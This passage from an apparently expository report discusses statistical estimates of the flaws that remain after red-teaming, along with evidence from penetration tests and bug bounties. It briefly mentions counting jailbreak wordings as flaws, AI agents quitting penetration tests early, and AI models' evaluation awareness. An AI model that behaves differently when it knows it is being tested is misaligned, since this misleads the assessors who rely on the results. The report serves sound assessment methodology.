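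Chao's lower bound estimates the minimum number of flaws nobody has reported yet. It is the square of the number of flaws reported once, divided by twice the number reported twice. Here that gives 15² / (2 × 5), or 22.5, and a small correction for the number of reports lowers it to 21.9. So at least about 22 flaws remain unreported, which makes the total at least 47.

The formula follows from the discovery model. Let x be a flaw's detection rate multiplied by the time spent. The team finds the flaw zero times with probability exp(−x), once with probability x·exp(−x), and twice with probability (x²/2)·exp(−x). Summing each probability over all flaws gives f₀, f₁ and f₂, the expected numbers of flaws found zero times, once and twice. If every flaw has the same x, then f₁² equals 2f₀f₂. If the flaws differ, 2f₀f₂ is larger than f₁² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The expected number of unseen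 flaws, f₀, is therefore at least f₁²/(2f₂), and it can be much higher if many flaws are very hard to find.

In the earlier example with 100 flaws, the team would have filed about 136 reports by day 20, including repeats, with about 16 flaws seen once and 6 seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new flaw is 12 percent, which is correct. Chao's formula gives a lower bound of 23 unseen flaws, but there are actually 65. Most of these are hard flaws that have had little chance to appear, so they barely affect the counts.

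Other formulas give different estimates. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reviews several, including two "jackknife" estimators. The simpler one sets the number of unseen flaws equal to the number seen once. The other doubles the number seen once and subtracts the number seen twice. For the 40 reports, they give about 15 and 25 unseen flaws, respectively.

The choice of formula can make a large difference with real data too. In one of Nielsen and Landauer's studies, 15 people tried a set of office programs and ran into 145 problems, of which 76 were each encountered by just one person. The equal-rate curve gave a total of 166 problems, leaving 21 unseen, while the simpler jackknife formula would give about 76 unseen. Nielsen and Landauer took the high number of problems seen only once as a sign that more participants would have found more problems.

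### Two teams searching separately

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and check how many have marks. Two teams can estimate the number of flaws in a model the same way, by searching it separately and then comparing their lists.

Suppose Team A and Team B each find 20 flaws, and 8 are on both lists. Team B has found 8 of Team A's 20, or 40 percent. If it has also found 40 percent of all the flaws, the total is 20 / 0.4, or 50. The teams have found 32 between them, so 18 are left. In general, the estimated total is the number found by A times the number found by B, divided by the number found by both. Nielsen and Landauer's formula for two evaluators gives the same estimate when both find the same number of flaws.

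The method assumes that the flaws one team finds are no more likely than other flaws to be found by the other team. This assumption fails when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, even if they never speak to each other. If two teams each spent 20 days on the example with 100 flaws, each would find about 35, with about 23 in common. The method would estimate a total of 53 flaws. Since the teams would have found 47 between them, they would conclude that only six or seven were left, when 53 actually were.

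Estimates of the total are also less reliable when few people take part. Nielsen and Landauer calculated that the standard deviation of their estimates was 21 percent of the observed total with four people, 9 percent with six and 5 percent with ten. These figures measure only how much the estimates varied, so even consistent estimates can be too low.

### How many more findings to expect

Assessors deciding whether to extend a search may care less about the total number of flaws than about how many more they would find in the extra time. The Good–Toulmin estimator uses the same counts to estimate this. If the extra effort is t times the effort so far, the expected number of new flaws is tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − ….

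For the 40 reports above, doubling the effort means t = 1, and the formula gives 15 − 5 + 5, or 15 new flaws. Böhme uses a different formula, which starts from Chao's estimate of the unseen flaws and gives about 11. By either estimate, another 40 reports would add fewer flaws than the 25 found in the first 40, but still enough to matter.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) warns that the Good–Toulmin formula becomes unreliable beyond a doubling of the sample. With t = 3, it gives 135 new flaws from 120 more reports, which is impossible if each report describes one flaw. Böhme gives the same practical limit for ecological estimates in general, which is to look no further ahead than the effort already spent. By that rule, a team that has worked for three days can reasonably estimate what three more days would bring, but not three months.

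A cost-benefit calculation can then help a team decide when to stop. For a medium-sized software project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that each evaluation up to the 16th was worth its cost, although the ratio of benefits to costs was highest at four evaluations. A team that stopped at four would therefore have stopped too early. The calculation requires a money value for each problem found, which is much harder to set for a flaw that could contribute to a catastrophe.

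### Böhme's species framework

Böhme brought these estimators into software testing by treating each input to a program as an individual organism and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest sees the common species repeatedly and misses many of the rare ones. Similarly, a fuzzer, a program that feeds many varied inputs to other software to find errors, keeps triggering the same common behaviours and only occasionally a rare one.

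Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. Here, a species was a distinct combination of the path taken through the program's code and whether the program crashed.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
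| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Expected wait for the next new path | About 1.5 minutes | About 15 minutes |

The fuzzer had found no crashes at either time. Without the estimates, a tester would have seen only that the last new path had appeared 18 minutes before the first check and 31 seconds before the second. This would have suggested that the search was nearer its end at the first check, when it was actually much nearer at the second. Böhme found that the gap between discoveries could change by up to four orders of magnitude several times a minute. A day without new findings is therefore a poor reason for assessors to stop.

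The framework can also be used to limit the estimated risk that remains when a search finds nothing harmful. If no input has caused a crash, any future crash must come from a path the fuzzer hasn't tried. The chance that the next input takes a new path is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash. After 24 hours, this limit was about one in 1.3 million. The limit applies only to errors that the testing tools can recognise, and only while the fuzzer keeps choosing inputs in the same way.

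The estimate of the total was less accurate at first. From the figures at 12 hours, Chao's formula gives about 6,370 paths. After a week and 973 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was almost a fifth too high, even though the formula is supposed to give a lower bound. This was probably because AFL changes its search as it goes, while the formula assumes that every species keeps a constant rate. In a larger study of six programs, with ten 100-hour runs on each, Böhme found that the estimates had fairly small errors, which shrank as testing continued.

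AI assessors can apply the framework to automated attacks, which produce many attempts and a record of each. But the framework requires that the same input always produce the same behaviour. For programs that involve chance, Böhme suggests treating the random choices as part of the input. With an AI model, this would mean counting ten attempts at the same request as ten inputs.

Assessors also have to decide what counts as a distinct flaw. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimation to the situations a machine-learning system meets in use, treats the definition of a "species", the type being counted, as a key step. Suppose the 15 flaws seen once in the 40 reports are differently worded jailbreaks, and an assessor groups them into five basic methods, with three reports each. No flaw now appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next report will reveal a new flaw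 drops from 38 percent to zero. Both ways of counting may be reasonable, but 38 percent is the estimated chance of a new wording, while zero is the estimated chance of a new method. A published estimate therefore means little unless the assessors also publish their definition of a distinct flaw.

### How the assumptions fail

Testers learn as they work, and an attack that works on one request may make a dozen others easy, so detection rates can rise suddenly during a search. Something similar happened in Böhme's experiment with AFL, which builds new inputs from old ones that reached new parts of the program. After ten minutes, AFL had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements. The extrapolation to 15 minutes was 71.7 percent, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent. A slowdown can therefore end when someone has a good idea, and an estimate based on the team's earlier methods won't include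 what that idea makes possible.

Testers also copy each other. Suppose colleagues hear about 10 of the 15 flaws seen once and reproduce each one. The list grows to 50 reports, with 5 flaws seen once and 15 seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 38 to 10 percent, and Chao's estimate of the unseen flaws falls from 22 to about one. Nobody has found anything new, so the count has to exclude copies like these.

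The opposite error occurs when testers avoid flaws that others have already reported. Almost every flaw then appears just once, so the estimates are far too high. Bug bounties that pay only the first person to report a flaw encourage testers to avoid known ones. Readers can't make any of these estimates from a published list that gives each finding once, without the number of times it was found.

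Testers with similar training may all miss the same problems. Miller's 1988 paper cites experiments in which programmers worked independently on the same task, but their programs still tended to fail together. In the study of the banking system, the curve fitted to the results of people without usability training levelled off at 12 problems, although 16 were known. Their findings overlapped enough to make the search look complete. A second team is most useful for capture–recapture if its members have different skills and methods, but then each team may find flaws that the other had almost no chance of finding, which reduces the overlap and can raise the estimate.

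The model may also change during the assessment. A new checkpoint removes some old flaws, may add new ones, and may shift the detection rates of the rest. Bishop and Bloomfield show that their limit for a flaw introduced by a faulty fix depends on the testing time since that fix. If the fix came on day 18, the limit for the new flaw on day 20 is ten times as high as for an original one, because the team has had two days to find it instead of 20. The difference shrinks with long testing, but a pre-deployment assessment may end days after the last checkpoint arrives.

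Flaws outside the agreed scope have a detection rate of zero. In the discovery model, exp(−0 × T) equals 1 for every T, so the chance of missing them stays at 100 percent however long the team works. If the example model had 50 more such flaws, the numbers in its table would stay the same, as would the counts of flaws seen once and twice and every estimate of what is left. Böhme compares the limits of a fuzzer's search to a net that cannot catch anything smaller than its mesh. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program with several separate modes of use, and find that testing time in one mode provides no evidence about reliability when people first switch to another. An assessor who has tested a model only in conversation can use these methods to estimate how many conversational flaws remain, but not how many flaws would appear when the model works as an agent.

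## What penetration-testing data show about time and scope

Penetration testers usually sell their time by the day or the hour, so their records should be a good source of discovery curves. But few firms publish any, and clients generally keep the results private under non-disclosure agreements. The published figures mostly cover how long a test lasted and whether the testers got in, and rarely include when they made each finding.

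### Rapid7's surveys

Some of the most detailed figures come from Rapid7, a security company that sells penetration tests and surveys its own testers after each one. Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2019* covers 180 contracted tests between September 2018 and May 2019. The average contract was for about 80 hours, or two working weeks for one person, though a few ran to several hundred hours. The next edition, *Under the Hoodie*, covers 206 tests from June 2019 to June 2020. Those contracts ranged from about 35 to 150 hours, depending on the size and complexity of the network and how deeply the client wanted it tested.

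In the 2019 survey, testers reported at least one vulnerability in 96 percent of engagements that involved a network or an application. *Under the Hoodie 2018* (Beardsley, 2018) used a stricter measure for 268 engagements and reported that testers had exploited a flaw in 84 percent of them.

How far testers get depends heavily on where they start. In the 2019 survey, only 21 percent of external tests, which start from the public internet, reached the client's internal network. In an internal test, the client usually gives the tester a connection inside the building. These testers collected sensitive information 87 percent of the time, and 76 percent of the time they gained domain administrator rights, which give control of practically every Windows machine in the organisation.

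The 21 and 76 percent measure different achievements, so they can't be compared directly. If testers who broke in from outside then did as well as those who started inside, about 16 percent of external tests would end with control of the domain (21 percent of 76 percent). Starting inside would make that result almost five times as likely. This estimate is rough, because the clients who buy the two kinds of test may differ, and a tester who has to break in first has less time left afterwards. But both kinds of contract averaged about 80 hours, so the length of the test can't explain the gap. Rapid7 attributes the low external figure largely to cloud hosting, because breaking into a hosted website often doesn't bring the tester any closer to the client's own network.

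All the surveys' data come from one provider, as Rapid7 acknowledges ("n=1"), and that provider benefits if readers conclude that they need a test. Some of the figures also rest on few answers, such as those in the 2019 survey on how testers divided their time, which cover only 42 engagements. Most importantly for the question of time, neither edition relates the length of a contract to the number of findings. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because clients with large networks buy longer tests and probably have more flaws.

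### Success and coverage

A penetration tester can succeed and still miss most of the vulnerabilities present. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared human professionals and AI agents searching the same environment. Every human participant succeeded by the usual measure, finding at least one critical vulnerability that gave control of a system. Together they found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, but the number per person ranged from 3 to 13. Even the most productive participant missed at least 36 of the 49, or 73 percent.

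Most participants found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. So little overlap suggests that more participants would have found more flaws. It also means that clients who hired different professionals from this group would have received quite different lists.

The study is unusual because it plots each participant's findings over time. The humans kept submitting valid findings throughout their allotted time, which suggests that they would have found more with more time. Most of the AI agents stopped early on their own, one in under 20 minutes and another in just under two hours. A longer window would have made no difference for those agents unless their stopping behavior had also been changed.

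The researchers also measured active time, based on how often participants typed, and found no correlation with success. Some people started automated scans and came back later for the results, so hours at the keyboard are a poor measure of effort, at least for comparing one person with another.

### The timing of break-ins

Researchers began collecting data on the timing of attacks more than 30 years ago. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment by Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and City University in London. The researchers planted no flaws and let students attack a network of 22 Unix workstations and a shared file server while other people kept using it. They wanted 10 to 15 attackers, and chose final-year computer engineering students who worked with computers in their spare time and already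 had ordinary accounts on the system.

The group measured effort instead of calendar time, because a month without attacks is no evidence that a system can resist them. They wanted effort to include the attacker's education, skill and experience as well as time and money. They hoped the experiments would show, among other things, how to combine these into a single number.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) hypothesized from experiments of this kind that an attack has three phases (*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*). In the learning phase, attackers are still getting to know the system and seldom succeed. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach in this phase to luck. In the standard attack phase, attackers use known methods and succeed much more often. Once those methods run out, they enter the innovative phase,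 where they must invent new attacks and succeed less often.

During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as expected if the chance of a breach in the next hour stayed constant however long the attackers had waited since the last one. In the equal-rate version of the discovery model, the average wait doubles once the team has found half the flaws. Jonsson and Olovsson's attackers showed no such slowdown while they still had standard methods to try.

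If the three phases are right, a discovery curve starts flat, steepens and then flattens again, and short tests would find even less than the discovery model predicts. Suppose a team spends 10 hours learning about a system without finding anything, and then achieves a breach every 5 hours on average. A 20-hour test would produce two breaches and a 40-hour test six, so doubling the time would triple the findings. In the discovery model, doubling the time can at most double them.

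Commercial testers also need time to prepare. In the 2020 edition, Rapid7 reports that planning and reconnaissance took perhaps 10 percent of the time in network tests and as much as 25 percent in more complex engagements. In an 80-hour contract, that is 8 to 20 hours.

Jonsson and Olovsson's work comes closer to a discovery curve than most, because it covers a series of breaches, not only the first. But several breaches can exploit the same flaw, so there may be more breaches than flaws found. The attackers were also students working on systems of the early 1990s, so the phases may differ greatly in length for professionals today.

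Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) tested the exponential assumption on far more data, using all the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution, which allows more very long waits, fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than an exponential one. A Pareto distribution, which has an even longer tail, fitted better for the time to the first intrusion.

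Differences between computers could produce that tail. If each computer has its own constant intrusion rate, and the rates follow a gamma distribution, the share of computers with no intrusion by time t follows a form of Pareto curve, [b/(b + t)]^a, where a and b describe the spread of the rates. With a equal to 1 and b equal to one month, half the computers would have no intrusion after one month, and a tenth would have none after nine months. An exponential curve that also reached half after one month would leave only 0.2 percent without an intrusion after nine.

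Holm also found that the time to compromise tended to fall with each successful intrusion on the same computer. An intruder can reuse a weakness, and a computer that has already had several intrusions is likely to be a weak one, so this trend does not show that attackers were discovering new flaws faster. Holm's data are in calendar time and do not record attackers' effort, so they cannot be used to predict what a testing team would find in a given number of hours.

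Other reports give only the time to a first success. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed security tests of American weapon systems. Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?* quotes one case from the review, in which two testers took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control. This is strong evidence that the system was weak, but it doesn't show how many other ways in there were. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* concludes that the Pentagon probably does not know the full extent of its problems. According to Lawfare's *Summary*, the testers had classified specifications but limited time and resources.

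The discovery model gives good reason to expect that testing eventually brings diminishing returns, but the few data available don't show where the slowdown begins. In the 2025 comparison, it had not clearly begun when the professionals ran out of time. Security firms often tell clients that after a certain number of days more testing is hardly worth the money, but they mostly don't publish a curve of findings over time to support this.

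### Time-boxing and what testers skip

In a time-boxed test, the client and the testers fix the number of days in advance, even if the system would take longer to examine fully. *Timeboxed Penetration Testing* (2026), by the testing firm Pulse Security, explains that clients do this because a thorough examination of a network with thousands of machines could take months, and the price depends directly on the time.

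Testers then have to decide what to leave out. Pulse Security reviewed five widely used testing standards and found that none gives a measurable or repeatable way to decide what to test first. Experienced testers often rely on intuition, which the firm considers unreliable because testers remember the suspicious features that turned out to be vulnerable and forget the ones that were harmless.

Its own method has four tiers. Testers start by mapping everything an attacker could reach and what each kind of user should be allowed to do (P0). Next they check for publicly known vulnerabilities and test the main security controls, such as logins and permissions (P1). They then feed hostile input into the system and look for information leaks (P2), and use any remaining time to widen the search (P3). For each tier, they record how thorough they were on a scale from "ideal" to "poor".

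Pulse Security argues that testers can't save time by looking only for severe flaws when they test for attacks through input, because checking an input field for a severe flaw requires the same process that would reveal a minor one. Testers can still choose which fields to examine first.

A time limit therefore becomes a limit on scope. If testers run out of time before reaching a group of input fields, they miss every flaw there, just as they would if the contract had excluded those fields. OSSTMM, one of the five standards, calls this kind of gap a sampling error and tells testers to report what they did not test. A client who receives only a list of findings can't tell whether a part of the system is missing from the list because it was sound or because nobody tested it.

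Clients can save time by giving testers more information. With the source code, testers can see all the entry points and permission checks instead of guessing them from outside. Pulse Security says this gives a more complete map of them in the same time, or an equally good one in less. The claim is plausible, but the firm gives no figures for the time saved.

### Fixed dates and late findings

Fixed test dates can cause problems even when testers have enough time, because the product may not be ready. In *Continuous Penetration Testing*, published by the security training company SANS, Wright describes a test of a talking doll that connected to a phone app. Wright's team planned four weeks of work starting in late January. They found flaws in the app, but the doll's software was not ready, and then the manufacturer had to change some of the doll's components. The team could not test the doll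 itself until late September.

They found that a stranger could connect to the doll over Bluetooth and make it say anything to a child. They reported the flaw and explained how to fix it. The manufacturer had already committed to a production schedule, and a delay would have meant missing the holiday season, so it sold the doll anyway. A year later, Wright bought one in a shop and could still connect to it without authorisation.

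More testing time in September would not have helped, because the team had already found the flaw. Wright argues for continuous testing, in which the team examines each component as soon as it is ready, and believes this would have caught the flaw in time to fix it. It might have, but the developers changed the doll's software considerably during the delay, so results from an early prototype might not have applied to the final product. AI assessors have the same problem with early checkpoints. Wright accepts that continuous testing costs more and is harder to schedule.

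Some findings from the US weapon tests also led to little action. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Pentagon weapons full of cyber holes* (2018), the GAO cited a test report in which only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier test had been fixed.

Known dates also let the defenders prepare. In another of Wright's cases, a client wanted to test how well its security staff would handle an intruder already on the network. The testers kept losing access within minutes. Afterwards the head of security operations said the company had cancelled holidays, authorised overtime and put the whole team on watch day and night. The testers had measured the company's best possible performance, which was little evidence of how it would perform on an ordinary weekend. The problem resembles evaluation awareness in AI models, although here the client had deliberately arranged it.

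### Rules of engagement

Before a test, the client and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which state what the testers may attack and how. Misunderstandings about these rules can have serious consequences. In September 2019, police in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two employees of the testing firm Coalfire in a dispute over the scope and legitimacy of their work. Prosecutors did not drop the charges until the following February, as Rapid7 recounts.

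Some methods that criminals would use are nearly always off limits to testers. Rapid7 says that clients rarely let testers try to knock a service offline, because few organisations want a real outage and the attack could also affect neighbouring networks. The Chalmers researchers had to make a similar exclusion because their students were attacking a system that other people needed.

Clients also often exclude social engineering, the practice of tricking staff into giving away access. Rapid7 treats it as a separate kind of engagement, and it made up about 10 percent of engagements in the 2020 edition, compared with 52 percent for external network tests. Yet it can defeat very good technical defences. In one of the 2019 survey's stories, a tester at a power plant told the guard he was there to test the wireless network. He then phoned her from the car park with the caller ID set to look like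 her IT manager's number, and got an escorted visit to the control room. A purely technical test of the plant would have missed this weakness, however long it lasted.

Excluding a single machine can matter as much as excluding a method. At a group of hospitals, another Rapid7 tester spent a day or two finding that the usual wireless attacks would not work on staff computers. He then noticed that the pagers used the same network, captured a password from them and got in. An unused X-ray machine still held an administrator's login details, which gave him access to the whole network. If the rules had excluded medical equipment, or if the test had ended after two days, the client might have received a reassuring report. A vendor picked these stories to be memorable, so they don't show how often such things happen.

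### Threat-led tests of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms, including banks, to undergo a much longer kind of test, called a threat-led penetration test, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm. Firms must do this at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows TIBER-EU, a framework that central banks were already using.

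The active phase, when the testers attack, must last at least 12 weeks. Before it begins, a separate team typically spends about four weeks gathering intelligence on the firm and its likely attackers. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) suggests another two to three weeks for writing the attack plan. The exercise therefore takes at least about 18 weeks before anyone starts on the final reports. The active phase alone is at least three times as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

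| | Ordinary network test | Threat-led bank test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 80 hours of work | At least 12 weeks of active testing |
| Target | The network or application in the contract | Live systems behind the bank's critical functions, and the people who run them |
| Social engineering | Often a separate purchase | Part of the attack |
| Defenders' response | Part of the test about half the time | Always part of the test, and the defenders don't know about it in advance |
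| Service outages | Usually off limits | At least one scenario must involve them, but testers may not deliberately interrupt critical functions |

The two lengths in the table are in different units. An outside attack team must normally have at least three members. If all three worked 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, they would work 1,440 hours, 18 times the average Rapid7 contract. But the 12-week minimum is calendar time, and the testers may work far fewer hours. They also spend some of the extra weeks staying hidden, which ordinary testers often don't have to do.

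The two kinds of test also have different aims. The European Commission describes ordinary penetration tests as detailed assessments of technical flaws, often in a single system. The bank testers work through at least three attack scenarios and try to reach agreed targets, known as flags. A team that reaches every flag by one route has met its aim, even if 20 other routes exist. The extra time therefore allows a more realistic attack but may not produce a longer list of flaws.

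The European Commission bases the 12-week minimum on experience with earlier TIBER-EU tests and on the need for enough time to carry out every stage of an attack, not on a discovery curve. Even 12 weeks can be too short. The ECB notes that real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits.

The framework deals with this through "leg-ups". If the testers get stuck because time is short or the defences have held, the bank can give them information or access to an internal system so that they can go on to the next stage. Everyone involved then learns how the later defences perform. The testers must log each leg-up so that nobody mistakes the help for a successful break-in. The bank should not use a leg-up to hand over the flag or switch off a security control.

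The rules also require the defenders and testers to replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. Once the authority has accepted their reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a plan for fixing every shortcoming, which the doll's manufacturer did not have to do. The plan must give the root cause of each shortcoming, the proposed fix, the expected completion date and the staff responsible.

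## What bug bounties and automated bug-finding show

Penetration testers stop on an agreed date, but a bug bounty can stay open for years, and new people can join at any time. Bounty records show how findings build up long after a contracted test would have ended. They also give some idea of whether new people find more than the same people would with extra time. But like most penetration-test records, they seldom include the hours spent searching.

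### Findings over a programme's life

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many organisations, using the date and amount of each reward up to February 2016. Most programmes received a burst of valid findings within weeks of launch and fewer afterwards.

For the median programme, findings declined slowly, with the number in week t roughly proportional to t^(−0.40). On this curve, a programme receives 40 percent as many findings in week 10 as in week 1, and 21 percent as many in week 52. (The label on the graph gives an exponent of −0.34, which would make the last figure 26 percent.) The running total grows roughly as t^0.6, so it increases by about half each time a programme's age doubles and never levels off. Miller derived curves of this kind for software with a great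 many rare bugs.

On Maillart and colleagues' own curve, the first ten weeks would supply only about a fifth of the findings from the first two years, which contradicts their claim that the early burst accounts for most discoveries. Some programmes also differed considerably from the median. Twitter's findings arrived at an almost constant rate, and those of the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

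Part of the decline probably came from people leaving for newer programmes. For every new programme that opened in a given month, each existing one received about 1.2 fewer reports. Reports can therefore fall because people have moved on, even if many flaws remain.

### New people compared with more time

Individual researchers ran out of findings in a single programme much faster. Maillart and colleagues counted how often researchers reached a kth finding in the same programme, and the frequency fell as k^(−1.85), so tenth findings were about 70 times rarer than first ones. When they counted each person's findings across all programmes, the exponent was only −1.05, which makes tenth findings about 11 times rarer. Researchers with many findings had mostly made them by searching several companies' software.

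Researchers also had a financial reason to move to other programmes. A researcher's total earnings from one programme grew as k^1.40, where k is the number of findings, because later findings tended to pay better. This did not make up for the falling odds of making each further finding. Multiplying earnings by those odds gives an expected payoff proportional to k^(−0.45), which drops by almost two thirds between the first finding and the tenth. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19. Neither figure includes the cost of the researcher's time.

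The number of findings in a programme grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of participating researchers. Programmes with twice as many researchers had 2.1 times as many findings, while those that ran twice as long had 1.5 times as many. Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory of software testing, in which each person brings a different mix of skills and habits and so finds flaws that others miss. They advise organisers to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well.

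The exponent of 1.10 may overstate how much newcomers contribute, because it comes from comparing different programmes. A company with generous rewards or a lot of flawed software would attract more researchers and receive more findings even if the last few to join added little. The decline for individuals is also ambiguous, since a person who leaves for an easier target looks the same in the data as one who has run out of ideas. Still, both results are evidence for bringing in new people. A developer that can pay for one more week of testing on an AI model may do better by using a second team than by keeping the first, unless the new team would spend most of the week learning the system.

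### How often two people find the same flaw

If each searcher reaches different flaws, two people should seldom report the same one. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) measured how often people reported the same flaw in the web browsers Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. They collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. The table separates stable releases, which ordinary people use, from development releases, which mostly testers use.

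| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that someone else also reported | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days from first report to fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Chromium's stable releases had 6.5 times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and those reporters had 6.5 times as long to rediscover a flaw before it was fixed. But the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues infer that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, because developers and testers have already removed many of the easy ones. The Firefox data support this less strongly. Firefox's stable releases had more reporters than its development releases but less time, which roughly cancel out, and the rediscovery rate was a quarter lower.

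In both browsers, more than 90 percent of the flaws in stable releases had only one reporter. So little overlap normally suggests that many flaws remain, but the browsers' developers were fixing flaws as the reports came in, and quick fixes lower the rediscovery rate even when few flaws are left. Chao's formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that people can still find a flaw after the first report. If 91 flaws had one report and 9 had two, the formula would estimate at least 460 unreported flaws, which could be far too high.

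The timing of the rediscoveries is better evidence, because Atefi and colleagues could limit it to flaws that were still unfixed. In Chromium, the chance that someone found such a flaw again on day t was about 0.01 × t^(−0.70), or 1 percent on the first day, 0.2 percent on day 10 and 0.04 percent on day 100. If every flaw were equally hard to find, the chance would be the same each day. The steep fall suggests that several people find the same easy flaws within days of each other, and that these flaws are limited in number, while the rest may stay hidden for a long time. Some early rediscoveries may have another cause. For example, flaws may be easiest to find soon after programmers introduce them, but Atefi and colleagues did not test this.

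### Insiders, outsiders and attackers

Google's staff filed 13,137 of the Chromium reports and outsiders filed 12,221, but the two groups tended to find different flaws. Staff most often reported a program reading or writing beyond the memory set aside for it, which made up 32.5 percent of their reports. Outsiders most often reported a program using memory it had already released. About 79 percent of the outsiders' reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50 percent of the staff's.

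Mozilla's staff and outsiders both reported memory-bounds errors in Firefox more than any other type, but in different parts of the browser. Staff most often reported flaws in the component that compiles JavaScript while it runs, and outsiders in the code that represents web pages. In both browsers, the two groups' reports also differed significantly in severity. An internal team can therefore run out of new findings while there are still many flaws for outsiders to find.

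The flaws that attackers exploited also differed from those that outsiders reported. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. The Firefox flaws were most often in XPConnect, a component that links JavaScript to the rest of the browser, where outsiders seldom reported flaws. These samples are too small to support a general rule, and they exclude attacks that nobody noticed.

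### Higher rewards at Google

Pay can change what people look for even when the scope stays the same. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for its least sensitive services unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July, using 957 valid flaws.

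The total rose from roughly 37 to 50 flaws a month. In the most sensitive services, the number rose from about one every three months to more than three a month. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month. Google also received reports of about 5.6 more flaws of high or critical severity each month, but their share of the total did not change significantly.

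Wang and colleagues summarise these changes as elasticities, which divide the percentage change in findings by the percentage change in the average reward paid. The overall elasticity was 0.2, so doubling the average reward would yield roughly 20 percent more flaws. The elasticity for the most sensitive services was 7.2, but the small number of flaws made the 95 percent confidence interval wide, from 2.2 to 32. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers were already finding nearly as many of the easy flaws as they could, but had more capacity to search for valuable ones.

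The overall increase is less certain than the increase in valuable findings. In October 2024 Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products, which may itself have drawn attention. When Wang and colleagues excluded all cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases for the most sensitive services and for exceptional reports remained.

After July 2024, researchers who had already taken part found fewer flaws in total than before, but more of the valuable ones. The number of newcomers barely changed, though a small group of them was unusually productive.

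Researchers found about six flaws in the most sensitive services in the 18 months before the change, and about 20 more in the six months after it. Some of the 20 may have been new, since Wang and colleagues had no data on how many flaws Google's programmers were adding. It is also quite possible that most had been there all along, even though researchers were finding few, because few people had thought them worth the effort.

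### Penetration tests and a bounty at FINN.no

Few organisations publish results from both penetration tests and a bug bounty. An exception is the Norwegian online marketplace FINN.no, which had used penetration testers for years when it opened a bounty in September 2019. Vaagland (2025), head of product security at FINN.no's parent company, Vend, compares the two in *The Bug Bounty Effect*.

Before its bug bounty, FINN.no learned of about 15 flaws a year. The average flaw had been exposed for more than 800 days, and the oldest had been in use for 11 years. The bounty has since produced more than 700 verified flaws, although this total may include the company's other programmes. Four years of penetration tests found 8 types of weakness, while the bounty found 22 in its first year and 45 over five years. The number of types only roughly doubled between the first year and the fifth, even though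 the crowd of searchers kept changing.

Vaagland puts the cost per finding at $400 with the bounty and $3,000 before it (or "> $2000" on another slide). Much of this difference may be because bounty hunters who find nothing cost the company very little, so the lower cost does not show that bounty hunters need fewer hours to find a flaw.

In one case the bounty clearly did better than penetration testing. FINN.no used a pattern-matching rule to block outsiders from certain internal pages. A bounty hunter found a loophole in the rule after seven days that penetration testers had missed for three years. Over the following year, researchers reported three more ways around the rule, which Vaagland attributes partly to FINN.no letting them read earlier reports.

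In 2025 a researcher reported that a software package published in 2019 contained an access key with owner's rights over the code for a core part of FINN.no's infrastructure. The package was outside the bounty's scope, and the platform's screeners would have rejected the report, but FINN.no accepted it and rated the flaw critical.

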